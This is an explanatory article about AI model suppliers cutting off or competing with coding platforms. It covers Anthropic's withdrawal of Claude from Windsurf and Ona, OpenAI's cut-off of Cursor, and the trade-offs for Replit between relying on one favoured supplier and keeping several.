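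When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin could offer it directly on the first day, but Windsurf couldn't. On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was also ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7, with less than five days' notice (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*).

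Windsurf's complaint is still available as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf wrote that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. It added that Anthropic's conduct could harm many companies in the industry, not just Windsurf.

Windsurf had three ways to limit the damage. It could buy access to Claude models from other companies that run them, but it couldn't get enough at such short notice. It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users away from Claude. It also let users reach Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, by pasting an access key into Windsurf and paying Anthropic directly. Techzine reports that developers complained this was more expensive and more complicated than getting Claude through Windsurf.

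Windsurf reserved its remaining Claude capacity for paying subscribers and warned them to expect shortages. Free and trial users lost direct access to Claude.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed within days that the company had cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

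The shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn some business away, and OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf explains why it chose Windsurf. Competition with Claude Code doesn't explain the choice, because Anthropic supplied its newest model to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which were also competitors. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep data generated by Claude from reaching OpenAI, but Kaplan doesn't seem to have mentioned that.

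Neither reason accounts for the short notice. Techzine dates the reports of a purchase to April, which would have given Anthropic several weeks to warn Windsurf. The Decoder dates the leak to only days before the cut-off, which would make the haste easier to understand. Either way, Anthropic acted on a purchase that had not closed and never did. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, in July 2025.

On July 16, six weeks after Mohan's post, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models the company had not been able to offer directly in May. Free users still had to use their own API key. The timing supports Kaplan's main explanation, because Windsurf's new owner already had a good relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic might also have found more computing capacity by then, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen the same week Windsurf changed owners.

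Anthropic did much the same a year later to Ona, which runs coding agents in online workspaces. By early August 2026, Ona had told its customers that Anthropic would end its access because OpenAI planned to buy Ona. It said this would happen within the week but gave no firm date. As with Windsurf, the purchase hadn't closed. Ona moved its customers' automated jobs to the closest OpenAI models. It also advised customers who used their own Anthropic keys to switch, although Anthropic had not asked Ona to disable those keys.

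However, Anthropic does not refuse to supply every company that a rival owns. After SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to the Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic already had a partnership with SpaceX. The two customers that did lose Claude were both companies OpenAI was expected to buy, and there is no sign that OpenAI was buying Replit.

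### What Anthropic sells that overlaps with Replit

A supplier can also hurt a customer it still serves by selling a rival product. On June 11, 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported that Anthropic's customers had come to fear its power and its competing applications. The report counted 13 tools Anthropic had built for particular industries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*. Some competed with startups such as Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers. Claude Code had overtaken Cursor and GitHub Copilot by then, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), a newsletter summary of the same report.

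The most detailed grievance concerns Claude Design, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked the design-software companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners, and both thought the product would complement their own. But according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic added so many features shortly before the release that Claude Design competed directly with their products, and Figma withdrew days before the launch. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later told an audience that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid", according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal article.

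These accounts of the launch all rely on The Information's reporting, so they count as one investigation. Field's remark independently supports them, though he runs a company that lost out.

Claude Design also makes prototypes of software applications, as Digital Today notes, which puts it in competition with Replit. The barber could use it to see what her booking page might look like before paying Replit anything. But a prototype doesn't store appointments, and since June Claude Design's users had been able to send their designs to Replit, so the product also brought Replit customers.

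Replit was also competing with Anthropic, its supplier. By the end of July, it had launched Replit Design, in which customers describe an idea, try out interactive mockups and turn one into a working application. Customers no longer needed Claude Design for that step. A supplier might reasonably ask how long such a partnership would last.

Claude Code overlaps with Replit less than it did with Windsurf. Windsurf's users were mostly programmers, who could easily move to Claude Code, whereas a Replit user like the barber would have trouble using it. The threat to Replit grows as coding agents get easier to use, because Replit has less to offer beyond hosting, databases and a simpler interface.

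Some developers also feared that Anthropic would hold back its best technology. It had limited what its models would do for people developing AI. Its stated aim was to stop foreign adversaries and rival laboratories from using Claude to improve their own systems. The Decoder reports a worry that the limits could spread to basic features of AI-powered applications, such as a chatbot on a barber's web page. There's no evidence that Replit's customers met such a limit.

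### OpenAI competes with its customers too

OpenAI was an odd choice if Masad wanted a partner that didn't compete with Replit. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has come with every paid ChatGPT plan since late April 2026, according to MindStudio's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI on Agent Token Access* (2026). ChatGPT is also aimed at the general public, whom Replit most wants to reach. A barber who already pays for ChatGPT can ask it to write her booking page, and may wonder why she should also pay for Replit.

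Anthropic did the opposite on the same day and barred customers from using their Claude subscriptions in other companies' agents. This didn't directly affect Replit, which buys models through an API, but it pushed people who wanted to use a Claude subscription for coding towards Anthropic's own tools.

OpenAI is also cutting off a coding platform. On August 28, nine days after announcing Free Mode with Replit, it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes November 12 as the final day and rules out supplying future models, including Astra. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, but their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

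OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. That is a more specific grievance than Anthropic had against Windsurf, but OpenAI also had something to gain. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Musk and Sam Altman had also just fought each other in court, so it's hard to separate the contract dispute from the personal one.

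Masad praised OpenAI as a partner seven weeks after the Cursor decision, so he had had time to consider it. He could still have preferred OpenAI, for instance because it gave more notice or because Replit had no plans to sell itself to Musk. But both suppliers competed with their customers and might cut them off, so these risks cannot explain his preference without some further fact about how each supplier treated Replit.

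### How Replit's case differs from Windsurf's

| Customer | Who acted | Notice | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Less than five days | Direct Claude access for free and trial users; reliable supply for subscribers |
| Ona, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Days, with no firm date | Claude through Ona's own account |
| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days | Astra at once; other OpenAI models from November 12, under OpenAI's proposal |
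| Replit, October 2026 | Replit, by Masad's account | None announced | No Claude model, as far as is known |

Anthropic stopped selling Claude to Windsurf, and Windsurf protested. Replit itself declared its relationship with Anthropic over, which an unnamed source denied. Anthropic has not publicly said that it withdrew anything from Replit, where Claude stayed on sale. The Windsurf case therefore helps explain the risks Replit faced, but is little help in understanding what happened in October.

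The cases also differ in ownership. Windsurf, Ona and Cursor each lost a supplier after one of the supplier's rivals bought them or was expected to. Replit stayed independent and only drew closer to OpenAI. When Masad and Altman launched Free Mode together in August, Anthropic would have had reason to act if it punished customers for such ties, but it kept supplying Replit with new models.

A platform needs notice so that it can find capacity elsewhere and adapt its instructions to another model. Windsurf had less than a week to replace models it recommended to its users. Cursor got at least 15 times as long and probably needed it less, because its new owner had its own model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor already offered on every plan.

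The law gives platforms little protection when a model supplier cuts them off. Since September 2025, European rules have let cloud customers leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them. Those rules don't help when the provider ends the contract, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out, and nobody has ruled on whether they cover access to AI models. A platform has only the notice period in its contract, which its users usually never see.

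Losing a supplier would also be harder on Replit's users than on Windsurf's. A programmer can use her own API key, although this isn't a full replacement. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies. The barber is unlikely to open an account with Anthropic. If the chatbot on her page runs on Claude through Replit's account, it would stop answering her customers until someone changed the model, even if Replit Agent had already moved to OpenAI.

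### The case for one favoured supplier

When capacity is scarce, a supplier has to decide whom to serve first. Windsurf was ready to pay and still couldn't buy enough. A platform that has promised a supplier most of its business has a better claim to that capacity, and to early access. In May 2025, Cursor's users could try Claude 4 on the day it came out, while Windsurf's had to set up their own API keys. Developers change tools easily, so a difference like that can lose a company subscribers.

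Joint launches also bring publicity, and Replit had them with both suppliers. Price is a weaker argument in Replit's case because any developer could buy Luna at the reduced price. A private discount could be worth much more, if Replit has one.

Whether such a discount justifies giving up other suppliers depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform spends $10 million a month on models, and one supplier offers 10 percent off in return for exclusivity. That saves $12 million a year. Suppose also that a sudden cut-off would cost the platform $50 million in lost customers if it had no other supplier ready, but only $10 million if it did. Exclusivity then adds $40 million to the cost of a cut-off, so:

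break-even chance of a cut-off = $12 million ÷ $40 million = 30 percent a year

Below 30 percent, the discount is worth more than the protection. For a company with no plans to sell itself to a supplier's rival, the real chance is probably well below that, so exclusivity may be reasonable. But the calculation leaves out shorter interruptions, which are more common, and the loss of quality on tasks that the other supplier's models do better. It also assumes that the discount lasts, though a supplier has less reason to renew it if it knows the customer can't easily leave.

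### The case for several suppliers

Kilo's *Your coding tool should not choose* (2026) makes the broadest argument for keeping several suppliers. It says developers should be able to switch models without replacing everything else, because models change in price and quality, services fail, and companies change hands. Kilo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells a coding tool that competes with Cursor and published the piece just after OpenAI's notice, with a guide for customers who wanted to leave Cursor. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Windsurf's experience supports it.

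Kilo also argues that a menu of models is not the same as freedom to choose, because it lists only what the platform offers today. The barber can pick Claude in Replit's Power or Max Mode, but she can't make Replit keep it there. Kilo suggests asking whether a company can profit by steering customers towards its own model. Replit does well on that test because it buys its agent's models from others, but a favoured supplier can create a similar temptation. If OpenAI gave Replit a discount that grew with volume, Replit would gain each time it sent a request to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

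A platform can protect itself by buying the same model through a second company or by having a different model ready. Replit has bought Claude through Google Cloud, which might help if Anthropic ended direct sales. It would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone and platforms needed a different model to replace it.

A platform also has to use its second model regularly. Instructions written for Claude may work badly with Sol, and the other supplier may not have capacity for the platform's entire traffic on a few days' notice. Replit already sends real work to both companies, so it could quickly move more to either one. It can keep that protection while favouring OpenAI for defaults and joint launches, as long as Claude handles enough of the work for Replit's engineers to keep the Claude instructions up to date.
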